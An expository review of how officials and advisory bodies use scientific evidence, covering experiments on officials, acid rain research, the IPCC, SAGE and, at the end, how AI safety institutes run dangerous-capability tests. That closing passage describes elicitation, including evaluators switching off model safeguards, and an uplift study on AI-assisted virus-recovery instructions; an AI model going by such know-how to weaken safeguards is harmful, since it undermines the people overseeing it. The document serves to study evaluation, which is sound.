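|---|---|
| No effect → large effect | +28 |
| Unfavourable → favourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| High → low cost | +5.7 |
| Needs new staff, money or systems → fits existing ones | +5.4 |
| Result not statistically significant → significant | +4.2 |
| About 20 → about 5,000 people in the evaluation | +3.2 |
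| Focus group → randomised experiment | +2.2 (could be due to chance) |

For example, suppose two programmes report the same reduction in evictions. Researchers tested programme A in a randomised experiment with 5,000 renters and got a statistically significant result, but the city council opposes the programme, which is expensive and would require new staff. The evidence for programme B is a focus group of 20 renters and a result that is not statistically significant, but the council likes the programme, which is cheap and which existing staff can run.

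- Programme A gains 2.2 + 3.2 + 4.2 = 9.6 points from its better evidence.
- Programme B gains 8.9 + 5.7 + 5.4 = 20 points from its practical advantages.

Programme B is therefore about 10 points ahead. Favourable politics alone adds almost as much as all three marks of technical quality together. The calculation assumes that the effects add up, as the researchers' main statistical model does.

Officials have good reason to consider politics and cost, since a programme that the council blocks cannot help any renters. But participants also gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. This is harder to defend, because the quality of an evaluation determines how far anyone should believe its findings.

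The imaginary city in the eviction tables had an eviction rate of 6 per cent, and a large effect meant a fall to 4.5 per cent. Among 5,000 renters, that is 225 evictions instead of 300, a difference far too big to be a coincidence. Among 20 renters, it is 0.9 evictions instead of 1.2, a difference that one family's luck would be enough to produce or hide.

In an experiment by Spohn and colleagues, participants rated the methods behind a programme as sounder when the reported effect was large, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though nothing else had changed. The researchers suspect a halo effect, and the result suggests that impressive findings can make officials worse at recognising quality. Recommendations for programmes with large effects were also more than 10 points higher when the table expressed effects as percentage changes than when it used percentage points or standard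 deviations. For example, a fall from 6 to 4.5 per cent can be described as a drop of 25 per cent or of 1.5 percentage points.

Sample size mattered much less in Spohn and colleagues' experiment, where going from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points, than in Nakajima's, where going from 500 pupils to 2,000 added 10.9. The two groups of officials worked in different fields and saw different numbers of facts, which may explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that Nakajima hid the findings and asked how useful a study was, while Spohn and colleagues revealed the findings and asked about a programme. Officials may prefer larger studies but forget about sample size once they see a result they like.

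Researchers also seldom report the practical facts that influenced these officials. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to check 15,995 research documents. About 88 per cent described the evaluation method, but only about 30 per cent gave the programme's cost and fewer than 12 per cent mentioned political conditions. The model will have misread some documents, but probably not enough to explain such large differences.

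Nakajima tested whether education officials change their recommendations when their beliefs change. The officials first predicted how much charter schools would raise maths scores in a city modelled on Boston. Nakajima then randomly assigned them to receive a forecast by other officials, an estimate by researchers, the same estimate with a short explanation of how school lotteries had made it possible, or no information.

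| What officials received | Weight they gave it at once |
|---|---|
| Other officials' forecast | 25% |
| Researchers' estimate | 36% |
| Researchers' estimate with an explanation | 34% |

The explanation seemed to make no difference at first. Six weeks later, however, officials who had received it still gave the estimate a weight of 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for those who had seen only the number. Understanding where a result came from apparently helped officials to keep taking it into account.

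In the same follow-up survey, the officials ranked five policy issues by priority for their own agencies, which they believed would consider their answers. Those who had received the estimate and the explanation did not rank charter schools significantly higher than the other officials did. This is some evidence that beliefs can change without affecting decisions, but the test was demanding, because an official can become convinced that charter schools work and still think that another problem is more urgent.

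### Changing a policy

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured what municipalities did. The team randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 participating mayors at a conference for newly elected and re-elected mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Thirty-eight per cent of the invited mayors attended, and a presenter told them about trials in which such letters had increased payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

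Attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, so the result is unlikely to come from mayors trying to please the researchers.

The experiment shows that research can change policy, but it does not show that the quality of the research mattered, because every mayor who attended heard about good trials and there was no comparison group that heard about weak ones. Hjort and colleagues accept that some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well.

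In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) were able to compare stronger trial results with weaker ones. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. The trials tested letters, emails and other messages to the public, such as a plainly worded notice about an unpaid fine. In 21 trials the city had already sent some version of the message, and in the other 52 the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked every city department involved whether it had used the tested message after the trial.

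The study is a follow-up of trials, not itself an experiment on officials. The cities had randomly chosen which people received which message, if any, but strong results were not randomly assigned to departments, so the comparisons could reflect other differences between the departments.

Departments adopted the tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent. The strength of the evidence made little difference overall, as departments adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 per cent of the others. They adopted 38 per cent of the messages in the top third by effect size and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but chance could explain that gap.

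Fit with existing practice mattered far more. If the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial, it adopted the new wording 67 per cent of the time. If it had first sent the message for the trial, the figure was 12 per cent. Researchers and other forecasters had expected a gap of 11 points between the two groups, and it turned out to be 55. Combining the paper's percentages gives these counts:

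| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| City first sent it for the trial | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

The top row suggests that departments responded to strong evidence when acting on it only required rewording a letter. With so few trials, two or three different decisions would have changed this result. In the bottom row, departments dropped almost everything they had tested, including two new messages that had each improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. Averaging all 73 trials hides this difference and makes it look as if evidence hardly affects any department's decisions.

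DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap in adoption between existing and new communications to inertia. A department that sends a letter every year already has staff and a routine for it, whereas somebody has to set up a new letter again after the trial ends. Printing and postage costs do not explain the gap, which was just as large for emails and other online messages. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

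City staff gave a similar explanation. When the researchers asked what would help them adopt successful messages, staff ranked having senior decision-makers make it a priority first and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. The researchers estimate that cities gained only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every version that worked.

### Easy decisions and willing participants

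The people in these studies were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 local government employees, and 0.7 per cent took part. Many of Vivalt and Coville's participants were attending workshops on how to evaluate programmes, and the American cities had volunteered to run trials. If these officials gave little attention to a study's design, other officials may give it less.

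Most of the decisions were also small and administrative. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. The American cities had dealt with political and legal objections before their trials began, so the follow-up is weak evidence of how much political acceptability matters. A ministry deciding whether to ban a chemical would face organised opposition, and its choice could be expensive to reverse.

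Experiments on contested subjects are rarer. Nakajima describes one by Lee, who found that elected American officials listened to experts on needle exchanges, genetically modified organisms and rent control. This is more encouraging than the Danish results, but Lee tested whether officials follow experts at all, not whether they can tell strong evidence from weak. DellaVigna and colleagues list a study on new technology, in which Mehmood and colleagues trained 301 Pakistani deputy ministers and measured their support for using AI in policy. That study did not test how officials respond to the quality of evidence either.

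Quality was unusually easy to see in most of these experiments, because the researchers put the sample size or the method next to the result. The weaknesses in advice about an uncertain risk are often harder to find. In the dioxin study, for example, the weaknesses were in how pathologists had classified borderline tumours, which a line in a table could not have shown an official. An official who can tell that a sample of 5,000 people is better than a sample of 20 may be unable to judge that kind of evidence, and would have to rely on an adviser.

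Officials may also be indifferent to method partly because they rely on advisers to judge it. A mayor at a session run by a trusted association can reasonably assume that somebody has already rejected the bad studies, and participants in a university survey may assume the same. Researchers could test this by telling some officials that an expert committee had checked a study and telling others that nobody had. If the second group paid more attention to the method, this would suggest that officials' indifference comes less from ignorance than from leaving the checking to others.

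## Case studies of advisory bodies and scientific assessments

Unlike most experiments on officials, case studies can follow a large, contested decision for years, but the researcher controls nothing and has to work out afterwards what influenced the outcome. Acid rain allows an unusually close comparison because the United States and Europe faced the same pollution in the 1980s and both funded years of research into it.

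### Two research efforts on acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other gases from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in cloud droplets. It can kill the fish in a lake and wash nutrients out of soil, often far from the source.

In 1980 the US Congress authorised a ten-year research programme that became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), according to the National Academies. Janetos, who managed research at the Environmental Protection Agency at the time, writes in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience* that more than a dozen agencies took part and that the budget peaked at over 60 million dollars a year. Russell, in *NAPAP*, credits the programme with an unprecedented body of research but thinks it had almost no influence on the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which capped sulphur emissions and let power companies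 trade emission permits.

Janetos puts much of the blame on the choice of questions. By the mid-1980s, scientists largely agreed that acid rain was acidifying lakes and that most of the sulphur came from coal-fired power stations. Officials wanted to know how many lakes it had damaged, whether the damage would get worse and whether it would accelerate past some threshold. But the programme had studied the pollution in the order it travelled, from the chimney through the atmosphere to the lake, and had spent most of its money on atmospheric research. Ecological fieldwork takes longer, so it could not catch up once the debate became urgent.

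The Environmental Protection Agency's survey of acidified lakes and streams later in the decade helped. But most of the technical detail from the atmospheric research played no significant part in the debate over tradable permits. Research on damage to buildings ignored the factors that people consider when they decide whether to repaint or replace something, and Janetos calls the resulting cost estimates largely irrelevant.

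Russell adds that NAPAP did too little to assess what its findings meant and communicated them too late. When Kulp, the programme's former research director, wrote about acid rain in the winter of 1990, Congress was already debating several bills, including the president's proposal.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, began building a computer model called RAINS in 1983. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, describe how the model linked emissions and the cost of cutting them to the damage they caused where the wind carried them. After a few hours' training, an official could use the model to estimate what a proposed cut in emissions would cost and what it would protect, usually within minutes.

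European governments had agreed in 1985 to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent each, and they were planning a second uniform cut of 60 per cent. Modelling with RAINS suggested a cheaper approach based on critical loads. A critical load is the most acid an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. It is high on soils formed from limestone, which neutralises acid, and low on soils formed from granite.

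As a simplified example, suppose two countries each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Country A's pollution falls on granite, and A can cut emissions for 200 euros a tonne. Country B's pollution falls on limestone, and B can cut emissions for 1,000 euros a tonne.

| | Uniform cut of 60% | Targeted cuts (A 80%, B 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to A | €12 million | €16 million |
| Cost to B | €60 million | €10 million |
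| Total cost | €72 million | €26 million |
| Pollution still falling on granite | 40,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |

The targeted plan halves the pollution that does harm and costs about a third as much, but A pays more than before while B saves 50 million euros. Hordijk and Amann write that negotiators found this hard to accept, because a uniform cut looks fair and unequal cuts can distort competition.

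In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to compare several scenarios. In one of them, only 7 per cent of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical load, compared with 30 per cent in 1990. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the treaty governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimate that it saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform cut.

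| | NAPAP | RAINS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does acid rain form, travel and do damage? | Who should cut emissions, by how much and at what cost? |
| Timing | The ten-year programme was finishing as Congress debated the law | Negotiators requested scenarios two years before they signed |
| Form | Research reports with little assessment of what they implied | Options with costs and effects for each country |
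| Participation | Agencies' research branches ran it, and policy officials sat on an oversight board | Countries checked the input data, and negotiators asked for the scenarios |

### Other explanations for the difference

The table suggests that usability decided the outcome, but the two decisions themselves also differed. A treaty needs the consent of every government that signs it, so each government had to know what it would pay, whereas Congress could pass a law over the objections of the states that would lose by it. Tradable permits also let companies find the cheapest cuts, so Congress needed a national total more than a plan for each region. American legislators might so have made little use of a model like RAINS even if they had had one. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* also points to different attitudes to models on the two continents.

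Politics may have mattered more than anything NAPAP did. Russell partly blames political forces that wanted a law rather than a full discussion of the issues. If those forces were strong enough, clearer and earlier reports would have changed little.

One can also define influence too narrowly. *The Scientist's Confronting Acid Rain* describes the 1990 amendments as NAPAP's legacy. Janetos takes a position in between, arguing that nobody could have proposed specific targets and emissions caps without understanding how the atmosphere behaves. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the programme despite its lack of influence on the law (Moynihan, in *Acid precipitation and scientific fallout*). Congress made little instrumental use of the research in writing the law, but it evidently still wanted the researchers' help, since the amendments required NAPAP to report to Congress on the costs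 and benefits of the new controls.

Most of this evidence comes from people who took part. Hordijk had led the project that developed RAINS, and Amann was still leading work on it when they wrote their account. Their central claim can still be checked by comparing the 1992 scenario with the national limits in the treaty. The treaty's effect is harder to establish. European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60 per cent over twenty years, but Hordijk and Amann attribute part of the reduction to changes in energy use and technology.

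Technical quality probably does not explain the contrast, since Russell and Janetos both think much of NAPAP's science was good. But nobody has assessed the two efforts by a common standard, and some scientists complained that NAPAP's summaries understated the damage documented in its own studies.

### Water, weather and maize

Cash and colleagues support their framework of credibility, salience and legitimacy with similar comparisons. In two of their four areas, they compare one place where researchers and users worked together and another where they did not.

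Farmers on the American Great Plains were draining the aquifer beneath them faster than it refilled. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and an agricultural adviser employed by the county brought farmers, state officials and scientists together to build a model of the aquifer. The farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from maize to wheat. Federal scientists did the modelling and had it peer reviewed, and local technicians measured the wells. In parts of Texas, by contrast, water districts were ready to regulate pumping in the late 1990s but had few links with scientists and no model to help them compare the options or persuade farmers that limits were worthwhile.

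The second comparison concerns El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. A centre founded in 1994 produced forecasts for Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands. Its staff met local water managers regularly and used the managers' rainfall and river data in the forecasts. Southern Africa had no equivalent, and forecasts reached farmers late. Many did not know how to interpret them or could not afford to act on them.

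Cash and colleagues call a body like the Pacific centre a boundary organisation, one that works between researchers and policymakers and answers to both. The centre needed money from a federal agency, but it also needed the cooperation of island managers, who could withdraw it if the forecasts were useless. Cash and colleagues argue that, besides passing messages, such bodies translate jargon, mediate disputes, and let users influence the questions but not the answers.

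A lack of resources could also explain the southern African case, because farmers with no savings and no access to different seed can do little with a forecast, however good the organisation that delivers it.

In the third area, maize and wheat breeding, breeders had kept farmers out of their trials because they feared losing control of the experiments, and they had produced crops that farmers disliked for their taste or could not store. An international research centre in Mexico was trying to breed crops with farmers instead, but Cash and colleagues say it was too early to know the effects.

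They describe their method without giving a rule for choosing cases or a common measure of effectiveness. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later application of the framework, reports that the 2003 version drew on more than 30 case studies, but a larger number does not solve the problem of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 assessments involve their users closely and 20 do not, and half of each group influences policy. Involving users then makes no difference. But a researcher who studies only the 50 successes will find that 40 of them, or 80 per cent, involved their users, and may conclude that this is why they succeeded.

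Case studies can still show how something happens. The Nebraska case shows one way a farmer's question about pumping can reach a federal scientist and the answer can get back to the farmer. To find out how often this makes a difference, researchers would have to choose assessments without knowing their results and include those that failed.

### Different users need different qualities

William Clark, one of the framework's developers, later examined a programme that studied alternatives to slash-and-burn farming in tropical forests. In *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (2010), Clark, Tomich and colleagues found that research needed different qualities depending on its use.

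- When researchers used findings only to improve their own understanding, the main challenge was credibility.
- When one decision-maker, such as a farmer or a minister, used them to make a choice, they also had to be relevant.
- When several parties in conflict used them in a negotiation, the process also had to seem fair to each of them.

A minister who trusts an adviser may not care who else the adviser consulted, at least until the decision becomes controversial. This qualifies the earlier claim that a report is likely to fail if it falls short on any one of the three qualities.

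The Sumberjaya region of Sumatra, in Indonesia, is the clearest example of the third situation. Small farmers had cleared rainforest there to grow coffee, and officials believed this damaged the water supply downstream. In the early 1990s, police evicted some of the farmers. The government later offered farmers permits to stay if they managed the land well, but farmers distrusted officials, and nobody agreed on what good management meant.

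The researchers thought that advising only one side would make them look like its advocates. They held separate talks with farmers, regional officials, campaign groups and national forestry experts, and later brought them together. Their main finding was that coffee farms with a mix of trees could provide an income and still protect the water supply. All the parties had doubted this, but they accepted a permit system based on the finding. Four years after the work began, an independent analysis concluded that the permits had contributed significantly to sustainable development in the area.

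Credibility in this programme also required more than peer review. The natural scientists who dominated its early years tried to study farmers' incentives themselves and produced mediocre work. The research improved when social scientists joined them, partly because shared field trips helped the two groups respect each other.

Clark and colleagues relied on interviews with 74 people, an online consultation with 42 of the programme's researchers and fieldwork in Indonesia. They chose the programme partly because it was innovative and had won an award, so this case cannot show how such programmes usually perform. They also had ties to the programme. Clark had led an external evaluation of it, and Tomich had run the consultation, which was a self-assessment.

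### Scientists and governments in the IPCC

The IPCC, the international climate panel, gives governments a formal part in its work. They request each report and agree its outline. Scientists then write the chapters and respond to comments from other experts and from governments. They also draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must approve line by line, by consensus, at a meeting with the authors. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating their text.

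In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) traced how the summaries changed before publication. Government review and approval generally made them longer. In one summary that the researchers followed from draft to publication, its authors' revisions before the approval meeting mostly improved clarity and rigour. Changes at the meeting focused more on policy relevance, a fuller range of examples and the finer points of expert judgement.

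The main exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which delegates could not agree, and these became shorter. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. The information stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. Approval can therefore make a summary less complete without making any of it false, which resembles what Parkhurst calls issue bias.

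Governments find it harder to disown an assessment when they can veto its summary. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) draws on interviews and workshops with people who had worked on biodiversity assessments. Participants thought that the power of veto increased governments' commitment to the IPCC's summaries, although it also allowed vested interests to hold up the work. One interviewee said that governments felt free to ignore another report, the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, because they had neither asked for it nor shaped it.

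Some of the world's leading biodiversity scientists wrote the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the mid-1990s, but Cash and colleagues report that the governments it was meant for had little interest in its questions and largely ignored it. One of Sarkki's interviewees regarded it as useful groundwork for later biodiversity assessments, which had closer links to governments. A study that ended a few years after publication would therefore have missed part of the assessment's effect.

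Fairness can also make a report harder to use. Sarkki and colleagues describe research by Girod and others on the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which are alternative accounts of how global emissions might develop. Including many conflicting views produced a large number of complicated scenarios. Girod argued that fewer, simpler scenarios would be more relevant and credible, but would leave out less typical views.

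### SAGE during the pandemic

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together scientists from inside and outside government, had days to advise on Covid-19, whereas an IPCC report takes years. In mid-March 2020, its modellers realised that cases were doubling about every three days rather than every five or six, and SAGE advised the government to bring in further restrictions as soon as possible. The prime minister announced a lockdown on 23 March.

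The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its 2025 report on political decisions that the response had been "too little, too late". It cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The inquiry thought that SAGE had given good advice very quickly, but that the government had made it less effective by not setting clear objectives.

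Without an objective, even a correct forecast may not help with a decision. For example, modellers might predict that closing pubs will cut infections by a fifth. That reduction may be enough if the government wants to keep hospitals from overflowing, but not if it wants to stop the virus from spreading. Scientists who do not know the ministers' goal must either guess it or describe the effects of every measure and leave ministers to draw the conclusions.

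The inquiry's 2024 report on preparations before the pandemic found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options, and had not challenged the advice enough. The inquiry also blamed groupthink among the advisers. A committee whose members think alike can work quickly, but its members are more likely to share a mistaken assumption.

### Two pieces of advice in Austria

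Outsiders seldom see how an advisory body tries to ensure the quality of its advice. In *Quality Management in Science Advice* (2026), Buntfuß and König describe two processes at the Austrian Council for Sciences, Technology, and Innovation (FORWIT), where they both work. Parliament created the council in 2023 to advise the government on research and innovation.

The council began the first process itself. Its new members wanted to influence the government that would take office after the 2024 election, so they started drafting recommendations almost immediately, before the council had settled its procedures. The recommendations covered twelve areas, from cyber threats and school reform to a common European financial market. An attempt to involve outside experts failed, and the ministries had no chance to comment on drafts. Council staff then searched for literature to support the existing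 text and added it as endnotes.

These endnotes show how perceived credibility can differ from technical quality. The recommendations came first, and staff had a reason to look for studies that agreed with them, but a reader who sees a long list of references may reasonably assume that the evidence led to the recommendations.

In the second process, a ministry asked for help with an evaluation of a university's medical faculty, whose initial funding was due to run out in 2028. Two council members and the managing director wrote a short opinion. They checked the evaluation against published Austrian standards, kept their comments on its method separate from their comments on the faculty, and related the findings to medical research across the country. They also stayed in contact with the ministry and softened wording that might have sounded like an attack. According to Buntfuß and König, both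 the council and the ministry found the opinion useful.

The paper concludes that advisers should consider credibility, relevance and legitimacy from the start, because these are hard to add later. This is plausible, but the two processes differed in almost every respect. The second had a client, a narrow question and an existing report to examine, so it might have gone better even with the same procedures as the first.

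The account also rests on the memories of one participant, and König, as managing director, helped to write the opinion it presents as a success. Buntfuß and König acknowledge the risk of bias, and their study was not designed to find out whether either piece of advice changed a decision. Pichler, König and colleagues (2026), in *Science, Policy, and Advice*, explain that this is difficult because, when advisers and officials develop a policy together, nobody can easily say what the officials would have done alone.

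### Whether relevance costs credibility

Cash and colleagues claim that making advice more relevant often makes it less credible. Sarkki and colleagues looked for such trade-offs in practice and found four common ones. Scientists and officials have to choose between advisory work and the work that advances their careers. The other three trade-offs are between keeping advice simple and explaining its uncertainties, between delivering it quickly and checking it thoroughly, and between researchers answering the questions officials ask and pursuing issues officials have not yet noticed.

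Two of the cases show how simplifying scientific findings can make them less credible. The summary of the third Global Biodiversity Outlook left out the uncertainty in its extinction forecasts, although the scientists considered that uncertainty one of their main findings. An interviewee thought officials wanted strong messages and that the science became less credible as a result. The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity project faced pressure to value nature in euros before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, and its scientists sometimes struggled to support the numbers officials expected.

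In the second case, however, credibility later recovered. The early figures attracted attention and strengthened the scientists' position with officials, which allowed them to be more cautious and explain more of the uncertainty in later work. Relevance therefore helped credibility, but the scientists took a risk, because officials might not have listened to the later figures if somebody had discredited the early ones.

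Openness about uncertainty can also backfire. Fisheries scientists have acknowledged uncertainty by offering governments a range of catch limits, which gave ministers room to choose the one they preferred. Governments often chose the highest limit or exceeded it. Fish stocks then collapsed, and the reputation of the science also suffered.

Some officials are willing to work with uncertainty. One told the researchers that it was "completely wrong" to think that policymakers cannot deal with ambiguity. This official added that scientists who present a result as absolute truth leave policymakers only the choice of obeying or ignoring it. Another interviewee said that officials were comfortable with uncertainty unless it made their earlier statements look bad. Sarkki and colleagues suggest that officials welcome uncertainty most while they are still defining a problem and least when they have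 to carry out a decision.

Planning or money also eases some trade-offs. A team that knows its deadline two years ahead can finish its peer review in time, as IIASA could when negotiators asked for scenarios in 1992. Paying contributors would have helped the UK's National Ecosystem Assessment, where, according to an interviewee, volunteers were too exhausted to continue after 13 months.

The evidence for all four trade-offs is limited. The two workshops had 11 participants each, and seven of the eight interviewees were scientists. The researchers also searched the transcripts for statements about tensions, which makes trade-offs easier to find than cases where relevance and credibility rose together. Most importantly, they recorded participants' beliefs about credibility but did not ask the reports' audiences whether they trusted the reports less. The study shows that relevance can reduce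 credibility and describes several ways this happens, but it cannot show that this is the usual result.

### When the science failed

In Texas and in the Global Biodiversity Assessment, scientific advice failed because of the questions it addressed or because researchers lacked links to the users of the advice. The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador failed partly because the advice was wrong.

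Canadian government scientists estimated the number of cod off Newfoundland partly from the catches of large offshore boats. These boats can seek out the remaining shoals, so their catches may stay high while the population shrinks. Inshore fishermen, who stay near the coast, were catching fewer fish and disputed the claim that the stock was healthy. The scientists had no procedure for including the inshore observations in their calculations. The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

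Cash and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of legitimacy, because the inshore fishermen thought the process unfairly favoured the offshore fleet. It was also a sampling error, because ignoring the inshore fishermen meant ignoring the data that pointed to the problem. A fairer process would probably have produced a more accurate estimate, which supports Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument that people outside science can sometimes improve its quality. Canada later opened its assessments to more groups, and preliminary interviews suggested that people found them fairer and more believable.

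The IPCC made a smaller error in 2007, when a chapter stated without justification that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Participants in Sarkki's workshops said that this let the panel's opponents attack its peer review. The claim was not in the summary for policymakers, so the delegates who approved that document line by line had no occasion to question it. Governments went on using the IPCC's reports, but one sentence had damaged the reputation of a document hundreds of pages long. The panel's opponents had a strong motive to find and publicise mistakes. A similar error in a report that nobody opposes could go unnoticed for years, so counting known failures cannot establish how common such errors are.

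## AI safety institutes and the technical quality of their tests

An AI safety institute produces much of its evidence itself by testing AI models, sometimes before their public release, whereas the IPCC assesses research published by others. The soundness of an institute's advice therefore depends first on how sound its tests are.

### Mandates and types

The UK announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted an international summit on AI safety. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced models, research AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government gave two main reasons for creating it. First, companies were doing most of the testing of the most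 advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, some tests require secret national security knowledge that only a government has.

The government also did not make the institute a regulator or let it decide whether a company could release a model. The institute would not declare any model safe, because tests might not reveal everything a model can do. This limited role resembles the EU's split between risk assessment and risk management. But the European Food Safety Authority advises a public body that makes the decision, whereas in Britain the companies whose models the institute tested still decided whether to release them. Those companies are therefore among the main users of the institute's advice.

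*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British institute with the first American and Japanese ones. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office also evaluates models, but it regulates the AI market too. France gave more weight to innovation, and Singapore assigned the work to an existing research centre. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends testing a complete system in the setting where people will use it. For a bank's chatbot, that would mean testing it on the questions customers ask.

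The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal measurement agency NIST and has a more openly national role. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and it also assesses foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

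These bodies belong to a network that also includes Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Korea. It was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods, run joint tests and write guidance for other evaluators. Their aims differ in part, since CAISI (2026) promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement.

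### From a threat to a report

An evaluation of a dangerous ability usually starts with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use an AI model to cause harm. For example, a model might help a person with no scientific training produce a virus. Choosing to study this threat is a judgement about what matters, because it leaves evaluators less time to study fraud or emotional dependence on chatbots.

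The evaluators then need tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a dangerous virus but are safe for volunteers to attempt. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people using an AI model as for people using only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates was smaller than this ratio of odds. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the figure for the AI group would have been about 54 per cent, or 2.7 times as high.

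Evaluators must also judge how closely a test task resembles the threat. Someone who can write good instructions may still fail in the laboratory. AISI reduced this doubt by having some AI-written instructions tested in a laboratory, and its internal studies found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as the purpose of the test requires. Evaluators may reword the instructions, give the model software tools, let it work for longer or switch off its safeguards. In the Trends Report, two weeks of such work raised one model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A model may therefore score poorly because evaluators did too little elicitation.

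Too much adjustment can make a model seem more capable than it is. Suppose a model answers each of 20 questions correctly half the time, whatever the instructions. If evaluators try 20 sets of instructions and report the best score, that score will typically be about 70 per cent through luck alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to divide their questions into three separate sets, with a handful for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the setup, and the rest only for the final score.

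Evaluators face inductive risk in deciding when to stop adjusting a test setup. They may miss a dangerous ability if they stop early, or exaggerate one if they build a setup that no real attacker could assemble.

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer. For laboratory instructions, AISI has another AI model mark each answer on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. The network recommends comparing such marks with human marks on a sample of answers. It also warns that evaluators who rely on automatic marking may drift towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

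Test results also depend on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. A model with an average success rate of 30 per cent has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. The average is more informative about an attacker who would be caught after one failure, and the 97 per cent figure is more informative about one who can keep trying.

Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, the government or the public. France's institute recommends deciding at the start who the work is for and which results would change what that audience does next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A developer that wants to repair a safeguard needs to know exactly how the testers broke it. A minister may only need to know how long a similar attack would take a criminal. Estimating that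 requires further judgement, because the testers are experts and the criminal may not be.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the published results

The Trends Report combines results from two years of work on more than 30 advanced models. It shows several signs of technical quality. Testers normally repeated each task ten times, human experts answered many of the same questions, and an appendix explains the error bars and the main limitations. The results may underestimate what models can do, because AISI did not always build special tools for them or give them as much computing power as they could use.

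Some of the headline figures are easy to misread. Models exceeded the experts' score on biology questions by up to 60 per cent, but the experts answered only 38 per cent correctly, so the best models got about 61 per cent. The error bars are also calculated as if each task were an independent observation, so they will be too narrow if many tasks depend on the same skill.

The length of a cyber task can be measured by how long it would take a human expert. The length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two newer models then exceeded the faster trend. Models that start at one-hour tasks would reach eight-hour tasks after two years at the slower rate and tasks of about 34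 hours at the faster one, so a department planning its cyber defences would need to know which figure was right.

The institute had called the eight-month figure an upper bound on the doubling time, so it was not exactly a mistake. But officials can easily drop that caveat when they repeat the number. AISI later found that giving models more computing power during a test also changes how fast the technology seems to advance, so part of the trend depends on a setting that evaluators choose.

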